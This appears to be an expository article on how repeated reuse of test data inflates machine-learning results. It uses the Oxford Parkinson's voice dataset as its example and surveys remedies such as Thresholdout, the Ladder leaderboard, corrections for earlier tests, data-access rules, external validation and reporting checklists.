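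### Which comparisons isolate reuse

Among these studies, only the Kaggle comparison isolates adaptive reuse by many people, and it does so reliably only for large test sets. The others measure it together with something else, or measure a different cause:

| Comparison | Cause of inflation it captures | What else could produce the gap |
|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images | Reuse over almost ten years | Harder images in the new sets |
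| Kaggle contests with random splits | Reuse during one contest | Chance, if the test set is small |
| Almost 50 methods on swapped labels | Selection within one study | Changes between scanning sessions |
| Published accuracy by sample size | All causes together | More varied patients in large studies |
| Genetic prediction models | Tuning and leakage together | Differences between diseases |
| Saidi and colleagues' model | Selective publication, and overfitting of any kind | Leakage that doesn't shrink in larger studies |
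| Autism challenge, new site | None | Different people and scanners |

Nobody can repeat the Kaggle comparison on the Oxford dataset, because Little and colleagues published all the recordings, leaving no private test set. In the gap between scores on this dataset and scores from larger groups of people, the effect of reuse therefore can't be separated from the effects of leakage, recording quality and differences between patients.

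### Private variants and automated search

Selective reporting has also affected chatbot rankings that have no fixed test set. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few companies could test many private variants of a model there and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will be about two standard errors too high on average. The site's operators replied that the gain is small in practice and fades as the released model collects new votes. New votes do remove the luck in the first score, but a variant chosen because it suits the site's voters keeps that advantage.

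AI agents that build models can try far more variants than a human team. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo et al., 2025) studied agents that enter past Kaggle contests by repeatedly writing and revising code, then submitting the version with the best validation score. If the agents had instead picked the version with the best test score, the share of attempts that won a medal would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher. This gap overstates what better validation could achieve, because the best test score is also partly due to luck.

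## Limiting what researchers learn from the test data

Adaptive reuse depends on feedback, because researchers can't adjust their next model to a test score they never see. Several remedies therefore involve hiding the test data, releasing fewer scores or making each new result harder to claim.

### Private test data

A contest organiser can keep the test labels private and score contestants' predictions. Kaggle also limits how often contestants can submit and rounds the public scores, as Blum and Hardt describe. The final ranking uses the private scores, which stay hidden until the contest ends.

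Each final score is then fair, but the highest is still too high because it is the best of many. To get a fair score for the winner, the organiser would have to pick the winning model using data from one group of people and score it once on data from another.

The organiser of a voice contest would also have to put all of each person's recordings in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, contestants could work out many of the hidden diagnoses by matching voices between the two sets.

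None of these methods can work for the Oxford dataset, because its diagnoses have been public since 2008. Anyone can score a model on them as often as they like, and no organiser can count or limit their attempts. Taking the file down would change little, since other sites have copies. Reserving ten of the 31 people as test data now would be too late, because researchers have already chosen their features and algorithms after reading about scores on those people. A private test needs people whose recordings nobody has released.

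### The reusable holdout

A contest ends on a fixed date, so its organiser can release the private scores once. Research on a dataset goes on for years, and researchers want to check their ideas along the way. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a program called Thresholdout that answers many questions about the same private test data, which they call the holdout. It works as follows:

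1. The analyst gets the training data and can use them freely. Only the program can read the holdout.
2. The analyst submits a question whose answer is an average, such as a model's accuracy. The program calculates the average on both sets of data.
3. If the two values differ by no more than a threshold plus some random noise, the program returns the training value.
4. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout value with fresh noise added, and subtracts one from a budget.
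5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

In symbols, the program reveals a holdout value only if

$$|a_{\text{holdout}}-a_{\text{training}}| > T+\gamma+\eta$$

where T is the threshold and γ and η are random noise. An analyst whose model does about as well on the holdout as on the training data learns only that the two values are close. An analyst whose model has overfitted the training data gets a warning and a corrected value, and pays for it from the budget.

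The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any member. If replacing one person in the holdout barely changes the probability of each answer, the analyst can't learn much about that person from the answers. Any model the analyst builds from those answers also depends little on any one person, so it can't fit the holdout closely.

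Dwork and colleagues tested the program on 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Their simulated analyst kept features whose correlation with the label, in both sets, had the same sign and was at least one standard error from zero. About 500 features should pass this check by chance. The analyst then predicted each label by a vote of the selected features.

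With an ordinary holdout and 500 features, the classifier's reported accuracy was over 63% on both the training data and the holdout. Each selected feature was very slightly correlated with the correct label in the holdout by chance, and these small correlations added up across the 500 features. On fresh data, the classifier did no better than guessing. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation or a bootstrap would not have helped.

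They then repeated the experiment using a version of Thresholdout with a threshold of 0.04. The standard error of each correlation was 0.01, so the training and holdout values rarely differed by more than the threshold, and the program mostly returned the training value. The analyst therefore learned almost nothing about the holdout while choosing features. The finished classifier showed essentially no overfitting to the holdout, and the accuracy the program reported was valid to within about four points.

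In another run, 20 of the 10,000 features carried a weak real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier through the program. The best possible accuracy on those data is about 61%, which is lower than the score the analyst had obtained on pure noise with the ordinary holdout.

The proven guarantee needs far more data than this experiment used. If an analyst asks 100 questions and wants a 95% chance that every answer is within ten points of the truth, the printed formula requires about 1.4 million holdout examples, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the settings in the proof for direct use, and their experiment shows that much looser settings can work with 10,000 examples.

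Looser settings don't help with 31 people either. If a model's training accuracy equals its true accuracy of 80%, its accuracy on 31 test people will differ by more than four points about half the time. These chance differences would quickly use up the budget, and a threshold wide enough to ignore them would also miss serious overfitting. The noise also has to hide any one person's contribution to the accuracy, which is 3.2 points with 31 people and 0.01 points with 10,000.

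Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler program, SparseValidate, that answers only yes or no. An analyst might ask whether a model does much worse on the holdout than on the training data. The program stops after a set number of yeses, so with a limit of two, there are only about 5,000 possible sequences of answers to the first 99 questions. If the chance of a false alarm is one in a million for a question fixed in advance, it is at most about 5,000 times that, or one in 200, for the hundredth question, even if the analyst chose it after seeing the earlier answers. With no limit on yeses, there would be 2⁹⁹ possible sequences, too many for a useful guarantee.

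### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed their leaderboard, the Ladder, for contests, where participants mainly need to know who is ahead. It releases a new score only if that score beats the best one so far by a set margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best.

Suppose the margin is five points and the best posted score is 80%. A contestant whose model scores 83% sees 80% and can't tell whether the model did slightly better or much worse than the record. If the model scores 87%, the Ladder rounds the score to a multiple of the margin and posts 85%. The posted score can therefore rise only about 20 times, however many models people submit, and contestants have far fewer possible sequences of posted scores to react to than on an ordinary leaderboard.

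The Ladder's error is the gap between the posted score and the true accuracy of the best model submitted so far. After k submissions scored on n test examples with margin η, Blum and Hardt prove that

$$P(\text{error}>\varepsilon+\eta)\le \exp\!\left(-2\varepsilon^2 n+\Big(\frac{1}{\eta}+2\Big)\ln\frac{4k}{\eta}+1\right)$$

A wide margin makes the posted score coarse, while a narrow one reveals more. With the best compromise between the two, the error is at most of the order of

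$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

The number of submissions hardly affects the bound, but the bound shrinks slowly as the test data grow because of the cube root. Halving the bound takes about eight times as many people, while halving a standard error takes four times as many. For each size, the table gives the error that the full formula guarantees with 95% probability after 100 submissions, using the best margin, and the corresponding guarantee for 100 models fixed in advance.

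| Test people | Largest error, Ladder with adaptive submissions | Largest error, models fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 113 points | 37 points |
| 310 | 49 points | 12 points |
| 3,100 | 22 points | 4 points |
| 31,000 | 10 points | 1 point |
| 310,000 | 5 points | 0.4 points |

With 31 people, the Ladder's error bound is at least 100 percentage points, which guarantees nothing because an accuracy can't be wrong by more than that. Blum and Hardt prove that, for k submissions and n test examples, no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times √(log k / n), so even the best possible design would give only a weak guarantee with so few people.

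These are worst cases, and the Ladder does much better in practice. Blum and Hardt attacked it with random guesses combined by majority vote, using 4,000 test labels. An ordinary leaderboard gave heavily inflated scores. On the Ladder, scores were inflated no more than the best of the same number of random guesses would be by luck, because each new record makes the next one less likely. Blum and Hardt also recalculated the rankings of the photo-quality contest under the Ladder. The only change in the top ten of the final ranking was that sixth and eighth place swapped.

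Both tests used a version that sets its own margin. A new model has to beat the current best by at least the standard error of the difference between them:

$$\text{margin}=\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

Here s is the standard deviation, across the test examples, of the difference between the two models' errors. In a test set of 31 people, a new model that disagrees with the best one about six people would have to be right about at least five of them to set a new record. If the two models were equally good, this would still happen about one time in nine, so many lucky records would be accepted.

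Judging roughly from the published scores on the Oxford dataset, a wider margin of seven points would have held back every later record on Ma and colleagues' list except their own 99.49%. Seven points is about one standard error for an accuracy of 80% on 31 people. A margin filters out small gains from luck but not large ones from leakage, which probably inflated the 99.49% score.

The guarantee also assumes that contestants don't pool what they learn from separate accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) puts the number of test examples required at roughly

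$$\frac{M}{\varepsilon^3}$$

for M accounts and an error of ε, leaving out logarithmic factors. A hundred cooperating accounts would need a hundred times as many examples as one. Blum and Hardt suggest running a separate Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of each team, which removes the advantage of having several accounts. Research teams that publish their scores are in a similar position to cooperating accounts, since each can read what the others found.

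### Counting tests across papers

Statisticians have a simpler way to charge for repeated use. They let anyone see the data, but demand stronger evidence for each new finding.

A significance test at the usual 5% level gives a false positive one time in 20 when there is nothing to find. If researchers run 20 independent tests of this kind on an open dataset, the chance of at least one false positive is

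$$1-0.95^{20}=64\%$$

If 100 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is more than 99%. Researchers usually correct for the number of tests within their own paper. The Bonferroni correction, for example, divides the 5% threshold by that number. But researchers rarely count the tests that other teams have run on the same data.

*Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* (Thompson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of two tests with p-values of 0.001 and 0.04. If one researcher runs both, the corrected threshold is 0.025 and only the first result counts as a finding. If two researchers run one test each, both results count, although the data are the same. Thompson and colleagues argue that neither the time between tests nor the identity of the researcher should affect the correction, because otherwise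 a team could avoid it by waiting between tests or giving some of them to other people.

They compared three procedures that correct each test for earlier ones:

- α-spending starts with a total allowance of 5% and uses half of what remains on each test, so the thresholds are 0.025, 0.0125 and so on. The chance of any false positive never exceeds 5%.
- α-investing also uses up an allowance, but each significant finding adds to it, so later thresholds can rise again. It limits the expected share of findings that are false.
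- α-debt, their own proposal, divides 5% by the number of tests so far, for thresholds of 0.05, 0.025, 0.0167 and so on. The chance of a false positive keeps growing, but slowly. With independent tests and nothing to find, it is about 17% after 20 tests and 23% after 100.

Thompson and colleagues were considering associations between variables, but the procedures could also apply to claims about accuracy. Suppose each new paper on the Oxford dataset tests whether its model beats 74.2%, the accuracy of labelling all 31 people as patients. The table treats that baseline as fixed and shows how many people the model would have to classify correctly.

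| Test number | α-debt threshold | Correct answers needed | α-spending threshold | Correct answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 28 of 31 | 0.025 | 28 of 31 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 29 of 31 | 0.0016 | 30 of 31 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 30 of 31 | 0.00005 | Impossible |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 31 of 31 | Almost 0 | Impossible |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | Impossible | Almost 0 | Impossible |

Under α-spending, even a perfect score would not be significant from the tenth paper on, while under α-debt the dataset would remain usable for about 520 papers. Thompson and colleagues use the term "dataset decay" for this loss of the ability to yield new findings. Because the models' errors are correlated, these corrections are probably stricter than necessary here.

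The team also tried the procedures on real data from the Human Connectome Project, a large collection of brain scans. They tested whether each of 182 behavioural measures was related to the thickness of the brain's outer layer in 68 regions, a total of 12,376 tests. When they corrected for all the tests at once, two findings were significant. When they treated each behavioural measure as the subject of a separate paper that corrected only for its own 68 tests, they got 30 or 44 significant findings, depending on the type of correction. Up to 30 papers could then have reported a positive result. Nobody knows which associations are real, but most of the extra findings are probably false.

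The number of findings depended heavily on the order of the tests. When the team ran the tests in random order, α-debt gave 2.8 findings on average, α-investing 0.5 and α-spending 0.3. When they made the two strongest results more likely to come early, the averages rose to 3.5, 3.5 and 2.6, respectively. Whether a real effect counts as a discovery can therefore depend on how many other tests people ran first.

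α-spending puts later researchers at a disadvantage. The first team gets the easiest threshold, while a team with a better idea ten years later may have no chance of a significant result. α-spending is also unfair to the people who collect the data, because they have to give up half of the allowance on their first test if they share their data. Thompson and colleagues fear that this would discourage sharing. Researchers would also have a reason to keep others away from a dataset, since every poor test uses up some of the allowance. α-debt avoids most of these problems by leaving the first team's threshold unchanged, but it lets the false positive rate rise.

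All three procedures need records that don't exist. α-debt requires the number of earlier tests, α-spending requires every threshold that researchers have used, and α-investing requires the result of every test in order. Any such record would omit unpublished tests. This is most harmful for α-investing, because published successes add to the allowance but unpublished failures aren't subtracted from it. α-debt is least affected, since even underestimating the number of earlier tests gives fewer false positives than making no correction. Thompson and colleagues suggest that data archives list the known uses of each dataset to help with such estimates.

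Counting tests also doesn't fully account for adaptive reuse. A team that picks features because they did well on the same 31 people has more than a 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% level, even if its own test is the first.

In the published peer review of *Dataset decay*, a reviewer suggests giving each researcher a random tenth of a large dataset, so that two teams would almost never analyse exactly the same data. This would make their chance errors less correlated, but each team would have much less data, which for the Oxford dataset would mean data from only three people.

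### Rules for sharing data

Some proposals rely on researchers to restrain themselves, and others give someone the power to refuse them. *Data overuse in aging research* describes a field where many papers draw on a few well-known studies that follow people over decades. Papers that report the same association from the same people look like independent evidence but aren't, and anything unusual about those people has an outsized influence on the field. The article compares popular datasets to natural resources that overuse degrades, and calls on researchers to conserve them for later generations. Its proposals include having researchers set some data aside and publish their analysis plans before carrying them out, which is called preregistration.

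Preregistration is hard to verify on public data, because a researcher can run the analysis first and register it afterwards. Even an honest researcher has usually read earlier papers on the same people before registering a plan. Thompson and colleagues propose a grace period for new datasets, in which the owners describe the data and let others register their plans before anyone can download it. This would suit a new collection of voice recordings but not the Oxford file, which people can already download.

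Journals can also set conditions. In July 2025, the *Journal of Global Health* published reporting rules for studies of large open datasets. *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* (Rudan, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduces the rules, whose stated aims include preventing duplicate publications, misuse of statistical inference and the output of paper mills, which are businesses that mass-produce papers for sale. The authors also stress that open data let researchers in poorer countries do work that would otherwise cost too much.

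The strongest form of oversight is a committee that decides who gets the data. Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025), in *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices*, argue for safeguards because generative AI makes it easy to turn free datasets into large numbers of weak papers. They describe the UK Biobank, a large British health study, as a middle way between open and closed data. Researchers anywhere can apply, including those at companies and charities, but a committee reviews each proposal and applicants sign a legal agreement before they receive data. The committee checks that a project is ethical and in the public interest, not how often others have already analysed the same people. The list of approved projects could still give a rough count of earlier uses, which no one has for a freely downloadable file.

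Advocates of open data object that such controls exclude people. Maupin and colleagues themselves call heavily restricted systems inequitable and warn that researchers with a particular agenda could monopolise them. The restrictions would most harm researchers who cannot afford to collect their own data.

Another objection is the amount of work involved. The blog post *How To Stop The Next 10,000 Bullshit Papers* points out that if every analysis needs a preregistered plan, somebody has to read 10,000 plans instead of 10,000 weak papers. Access controls move the work from many journals and reviewers to a few specialists who don't do it now. The post doesn't reject either idea, but the objection is serious for small datasets like the Oxford file, which has no staff to review anything.

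Some critics of overuse also want more open data. *Overfitting the Literature to One Set of Stimuli and Data* describes a public dataset of brain responses to 92 pictures of objects, which a large share of papers in its field have used. It warns that methods developed on this dataset may work only there, but it rejects the conclusion that the data should have stayed private. It argues that researchers reuse the dataset so heavily because there are few others like it, and that more sharing would reduce this reliance.

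In 2025 and 2026, the schemes in regular use were mostly the simpler ones. Contest sites kept test labels private, the UK Biobank reviewed applications, and at least one journal had special rules for open data. People who deposit studies in ICPSR's archive on ageing cannot approve who uses their data, according to its help page *Can I approve who uses my data*. Anyone who accepts the terms of use can have the public data, though sensitive data carry extra requirements. The reusable holdout, the Ladder and the corrections for earlier tests appear to have remained mostly research proposals. The UCI archive still lets anyone download the Oxford dataset with every diagnosis included.

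## Checking results on new people and by independent comparison

A team that wants to know how well its model works has to test it on people other than the 31 in the Oxford file, because earlier studies have already used their data. In external validation, the team freezes the finished model and tests it once on data collected separately. The new people had no influence on the choice of features or settings, or on the earlier papers the team read, so none of those choices can inflate the score.

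Before testing a voice test on new people, the team must fix the classifier, the recording instructions, the software that computes each measure, the constants that rescale the features, and the threshold above which a voice counts as Parkinsonian. If the team moves the threshold after seeing the new results, the new people's recordings have become training data. The same happens if the team adjusts the model after a disappointing result and tests it again on the same people.

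External validation is uncommon. Gallitto, Englert and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of machine learning models*, estimate that about 10% of predictive modelling studies include it. *From assistant to collaborator* (2026), a review of AI in the care of kidney failure, found it in 22 of 83 studies that used machine learning. None of the 83 reported a prospective clinical validation as part of its main evaluation.

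### How many people a validation needs

The number of people depends on how precise the answer has to be. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, turn the standard error formula around. If p is the expected accuracy and w the full width of the 95% interval, the required number of people is

$$N=\frac{4\times1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{w^2}$$

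They suggest a confidence interval no wider than 0.1, or plus or minus five percentage points. For an expected accuracy of 80%, that takes 246 people.

| Precision wanted | People needed at 80% accuracy | People needed at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ± 10 points | 62 | 35 |
| ± 5 points | 246 | 139 |
| ± 3 points | 683 | 385 |
| ± 2 points | 1,537 | 865 |

These sample sizes count people, so six recordings of one person count as one. Sensitivity is measured only on patients and specificity only on healthy people, so a team that wants to estimate both to within five percentage points needs 246 of each, or 492 in total.

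About 1% of people over 60 have Parkinson's disease, according to Sedigh Malekroodi and colleagues, so a team recruiting from the general public would have to record roughly 24,600 people in that age group to find 246 patients. Most teams instead recruit patients and healthy people separately. This works for measuring sensitivity and specificity, but it doesn't show how a test would perform in screening. If both were 80%, a test given to 10,000 people over 60 would correctly flag 80 patients and wrongly flag 1,980 healthy people, so only about 4% of those flagged would have the disease.

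In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) write that many published validation studies are too small. A common rule of thumb asks for at least 100 people with the disease and 100 without. With that many people, an estimated sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. They consider such rules only a starting point, because the number needed also depends on the model and the clinical setting, for instance on how widely the predicted risks vary. A model that gives probabilities should also be well calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the people told their risk is 30% should have the disease. Riley and colleagues simulated validations of a perfectly calibrated model with 100 people each. For people with a predicted risk of 90%, estimates of the true risk ranged from about 60% to 100%.

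### The same clinic or a different one

Testing a model on new people from the clinic that supplied its training data measures something different from testing it on people from elsewhere. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* uses the term reproducibility for valid predictions in a very similar population, and transportability for valid predictions in a related but different one.

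Let R be the published score, A the model's true accuracy on new people at the original clinic, and B its true accuracy at another clinic. The total loss then has two parts:

$$R-B=(R-A)+(A-B)$$

The first part of the drop is the inflation from selection, leakage and reuse, along with any luck in the original score. The second is the loss from moving to different patient populations, rooms, microphones or languages. Suppose a team publishes a score of 90%, and the model then gets 82% on new patients at the same clinic and 70% at a second hospital. Eight of the 20 lost points come from inflation and luck, and 12 come from the move. A team that tested only at the second hospital would see the 20-point drop but could not tell whether to validate more carefully or to train on recordings from more places.

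*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (2024) notes that most external validations rely on data that already exist or are easy to collect locally, and recommends choosing people who represent those the model is meant for. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that one good result at one hospital doesn't show that a model will work at others.

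### Speech models tested on a second dataset

Two recent speech studies show how large the combined loss can be. In *Evaluating pretrained speech embedding systems for dysarthria detection across heterogenous datasets*, Wihlborg, Goodall and colleagues (2025) tested 17 systems that turn a recording into a list of numbers. They trained a random forest on those numbers, kept each speaker's recordings together, and tested it on a dataset in another language. In *Evaluating the Usefulness of Non-Diagnostic Speech Data for Developing Parkinson's Disease Classifiers*, Zhong, Janse and colleagues (2025) retrained one large speech model on Colombian Spanish or Dutch recordings and tested it on the other language. Both studies had about as many patients as healthy speakers, so guessing gives about 50%.

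| Study | Training data | Test data | Accuracy within the training dataset | Accuracy on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wihlborg and colleagues | Spanish | Slovak | 79.6% | 51.1% |
| Wihlborg and colleagues | Slovak | Spanish | 60.3% | 54.1% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Colombian Spanish | Dutch | 78.0% | 52.9% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Dutch | Colombian Spanish | 74.7% | 64.9% |

The 28.5-point drop in the first row overstates how much models lose by moving to a new dataset, because the Slovak dataset is harder. Even models trained on it reach only 60.3% there, nine points more than the models trained on Spanish. The second row understates the loss by the same comparison. Models trained on Slovak speech dropped only six points when tested on the Spanish recordings, but they scored 25 points lower there than models trained on those recordings.

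Much of the failure in the third row came from the threshold. The model labelled almost everyone in the Dutch dataset Parkinsonian, with a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 7%. Yet its AUC was 0.74, so it still tended to give patients higher scores than healthy people. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, a well-placed threshold would have given an accuracy of about 68%. A clinic could set a new threshold using some local patients and healthy people, but it would then need to test the model on different people.

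Kopar, Gijsen and colleagues (2026), in *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus*, trained a simple classifier on the output of nine pretrained speech models, or on 88 conventional voice measures. They then changed the test conditions in steps and compared each result with cross-validation within one dataset. Balanced accuracy fell by an average of 1.9 points on a second recording of the same test speakers, made in the same session. It fell by 12.5 points with new speakers and different recording conditions but the same language and tasks, and by 16.3 points on a different dataset in another language.

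The team did not test new speakers recorded under the original conditions, which would have isolated the inflation in the original scores. Some inflation is likely, because the team chose which layer of each speech model to use by cross-validation on the same people used to calculate the reference score. But the choice of layer can't explain the worst result, a loss of 32.4 points when the speakers and recording conditions changed. That result came from the 88 conventional measures, which involve no choice of layer. These measures include jitter and shimmer, as the Oxford file does. The average loss was smaller when the team trained on noisy recordings and tested on clean ones than the other way round, although the noisy set had only 40 people.

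A classifier can also work on new people without detecting Parkinson's in particular. Kopar and colleagues applied their classifiers to a German group that included people with dementia. Only nine of 540 combinations separated Parkinson's patients from healthy people even moderately, and none of the nine distinguished Parkinson's from dementia. The comparison with healthy people had only 18 people on each side, so some or all of the nine may be due to chance. The team treats the result as a lack of evidence that the signal is specific to Parkinson's.

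In *All I Hear is Noise*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) found a possible reason why a new room matters so much. They cut the speech out of clinical recordings and trained a classifier on the joined-up silences. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct. For the Spanish dataset that Wihlborg and colleagues used, one set of features scored 0.71 on the silences and 0.72 on the full recordings. After they removed background noise, the silences scored only 0.54. In a separate dataset of people who stutter, silence alone was enough to identify where a recording was made, with an F1 score of up to 0.89.

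The effect did not appear in a smartphone dataset of 37 people, where the same features gave 0.52 from silence and 0.87 from full recordings. The test groups were small, with about 22 speakers in the Spanish dataset and seven in the smartphone one, and pauses can contain breathing. But if patients' recordings have a different background hum from the others, a model that relies on it will pass a test on new people recorded in the same room and fail in another room. Nobody can run this check on the Oxford dataset, because the public file contains no audio.

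Some teams report better transfer between datasets. Sedigh Malekroodi and colleagues describe a study by Favaro and colleagues on six datasets in several languages, in which average F1 scores were 85% when training included the test language and 79% when it did not. They also describe a study in which accuracies above 90% within single datasets fell to between 33% and 74% on others. *Physiological classification of Parkinson's disease severity using multimodal speech biomarkers* (2026) reports 92.3% on the Spanish dataset as an external validation. The original model sorted speakers into five levels of severity, so the team had to change the task to distinguishing patients from healthy people. If they refitted the last stage of the model on the Spanish speakers, the result is evidence that their features are useful, but not that a finished test would work on new speakers.

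### Registering a finished model

Readers can't easily check that a team froze its model before the validation. Ordinary preregistration doesn't suit machine learning well, because researchers can't know before collecting data which features or settings they will need. Gallitto and colleagues propose registering the model after training but before recruiting anyone for the validation. The team publicly deposits the model's weights and all the data preparation steps, so anyone can check whether the tested model is the registered one. Gallitto and colleagues cite two earlier studies that trained on only 39 and 25 people and validated their models this way.

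They also propose a way to divide a fixed number of participants between training and validation, called adaptive sample splitting:

1. Set the total number of participants, the smallest acceptable group for each phase, and the chance of a conclusive validation that the study must keep, such as 80%.
2. After every ten or so new participants, retrain and cross-validate the model. From the results, estimate how much better it would get if all the remaining people went into training, and how likely a validation on them would be to show that it predicts better than chance.
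3. Stop training when the expected gain is negligible, or when further training would leave too few people for a conclusive validation.
4. Register the model, recruit the remaining participants and test it once on them.

The stopping rule uses only the training participants, so it doesn't bias the validation score. In simulated studies on four public datasets, the rule kept 79% of participants for validation in a breast cancer study of 49 people and 8% in one of 150. A fixed 80/20 split between training and validation worked about as well in larger studies but often gave inconclusive results in small ones.

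In the two classification tasks, scores from the training phase and the validation differed by at most 1.2 points. The models were simple, and the team used nested cross-validation. The validation participants also came from the same datasets as the training participants, so the small difference is evidence about new samples from the same source but doesn't show how the models would perform at new clinics.

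A validation that is conclusive in this sense can still give an imprecise estimate of accuracy. If a model with 80% accuracy is tested on 18 people, half of them patients and half healthy, it has an 87% chance of beating coin tossing in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The 95% interval around its accuracy, however, would be about 18 points either way. Gallitto and colleagues point out that a team can instead set the rule to stop at a chosen interval width, which suits a diagnostic test better.

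Registration doesn't prevent selective publication, since a team can register five models and write about only one. But the other four remain on the public record, so a reader can at least count them.

### Comparisons by people without a method to promote

External validation shows how well one model works. Finding out which of several methods is better requires a fair comparison, which the inventors of one of them are badly placed to make. In *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences* (2012), Boulesteix and Eugster observe that hundreds of papers had each presented a new method for classifying gene data, almost always as better than existing ones. Inventors look hard for a programming error when their own method does badly, but readily accept a poor result from a competing method. They may also choose unsuitable settings for methods they know less well.

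A neutral comparison study, as they define it, meets three conditions. Its main purpose is the comparison itself, its authors have no particular stake in any of the methods, and they choose the methods, datasets and performance measures for reasons they can state. An ordinary paper's comparison of the competing methods is no substitute, even if readers ignore the new method, because its authors probably gave the competitors less care than a neutral study would.

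In *Applications of machine learning for computer-aided diagnosis of Parkinson’s disease*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) independently checked published results by reviewing 117 studies and running their own benchmark on five types of data, including voice. They concluded that the published results were hard to reproduce.

Neutral authors still need enough datasets. Boulesteix and Eugster suspect that the usual 10 to 15 are too few, because the ranking of methods varies so much from one dataset to another. If the difference between two methods averages d points and has a standard deviation of s points across datasets, an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level takes roughly

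$$D\approx(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{s^2}{d^2}$$

datasets. For an average difference of one point and a standard deviation of four, that is about 125. With 15 datasets, the difference would have to be almost three points. A neutral comparison on the Oxford dataset alone would remove favouritism but would still rest on one sample of people.

Collections of datasets make larger comparisons easier. TabArena, which Erickson, Purucker and colleagues launched in 2025, has 51 tabular datasets chosen from 1,053 candidates and a public leaderboard that its maintainers keep up to date. They run the methods under a common procedure, which addresses the problem Tschalzev and colleagues found with TabZilla, where a simple network beat all the published results after retuning.

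TabArena still has weaknesses. Several of its maintainers also develop methods that appear on the leaderboard, so it doesn't fully meet the second condition for neutrality. The test labels are public, so researchers can adapt their methods to the collection as a whole, although this is harder than adapting to one dataset. TabArena also leaves out data that need grouped splits, such as repeated recordings of the same people. A high rank on TabArena is a good reason to try an algorithm on voice data, but it gives no estimate of how accurately the algorithm will diagnose a new speaker.

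### What reporting rules ask for

Readers can judge a validation only if the authors describe it. TRIPOD+AI, a checklist by Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) for papers on clinical prediction models, has authors explain how they divided their data, built and tuned the model, and validated it. REFORMS, by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2024), covers machine-learning research in general. Authors who use it report how they kept training and test data separate and whether the two contain duplicates or related examples, which would include recordings of the same speaker.

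Authors can satisfy a reporting rule even when their method is bad, as long as they describe it openly. Reviewers use PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) to judge the method itself, both the quality of a model's development and the risk of bias in its evaluation.

Earlier studies left much room for improvement. Using the older PROBAST tool, Zhang and colleagues rated only 28 of the 117 Parkinson's studies (24%) as having a low risk of bias. Seven of the 47 voice studies gave no detailed account of their evaluation. Sedigh Malekroodi and colleagues found nested or multi-stage validation in three of 69 voice studies, and they did not summarise confidence intervals because so few studies reported them. Most of this work appeared before the new rules or soon after them, so it offers little evidence about whether the rules are working.

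### A checklist for a new paper on the Oxford data

A team can still use the Oxford dataset to develop a method, if its paper covers these points:

1. Speakers: use a copy of the file that includes the speaker codes, and state how many people it contains. The example below assumes 23 patients and 8 healthy people.
2. Folds: keep all of a person's recordings together. Four outer folds allow two healthy people and five or six patients in each. Repeat the procedure with different random folds and report the average, not the best run.
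3. Selection: repeat the rescaling, feature selection and tuning inside each outer training part, as nested cross-validation requires.
4. Variants: count everything the team tried, including what it abandoned. Five algorithms with 20 settings and 12 sets of features make 1,200 variants. List separately any features or algorithms taken from earlier papers on these people.
5. Intervals: give one diagnosis per person, for instance by averaging the model's scores over that person's recordings, since a vote among six can tie. Suppose the model is right about 19 of the 23 patients and 6 of the 8 healthy people. Its sensitivity is 83%, with a Wilson interval of 63% to 93%, and its specificity is 75%, with an interval of 41% to 93%. The balanced accuracy is 79%.
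6. Baselines: compare the model with rules that ignore the voice. Labelling everyone a patient gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. Labelling every man a patient and every woman healthy is right about 16 patients and 5 healthy people, for a balanced accuracy of 66%. The model in this example gets only four more people right than the rule based on sex.
7. Claim: deposit the finished model and the code that computes its features, so that others can test it on new recordings. The results in this example would support the claim that the method deserves such a test. They would not support a claim that it detects Parkinson's disease with 81% accuracy, even though it classified 25 of the 31 people correctly.
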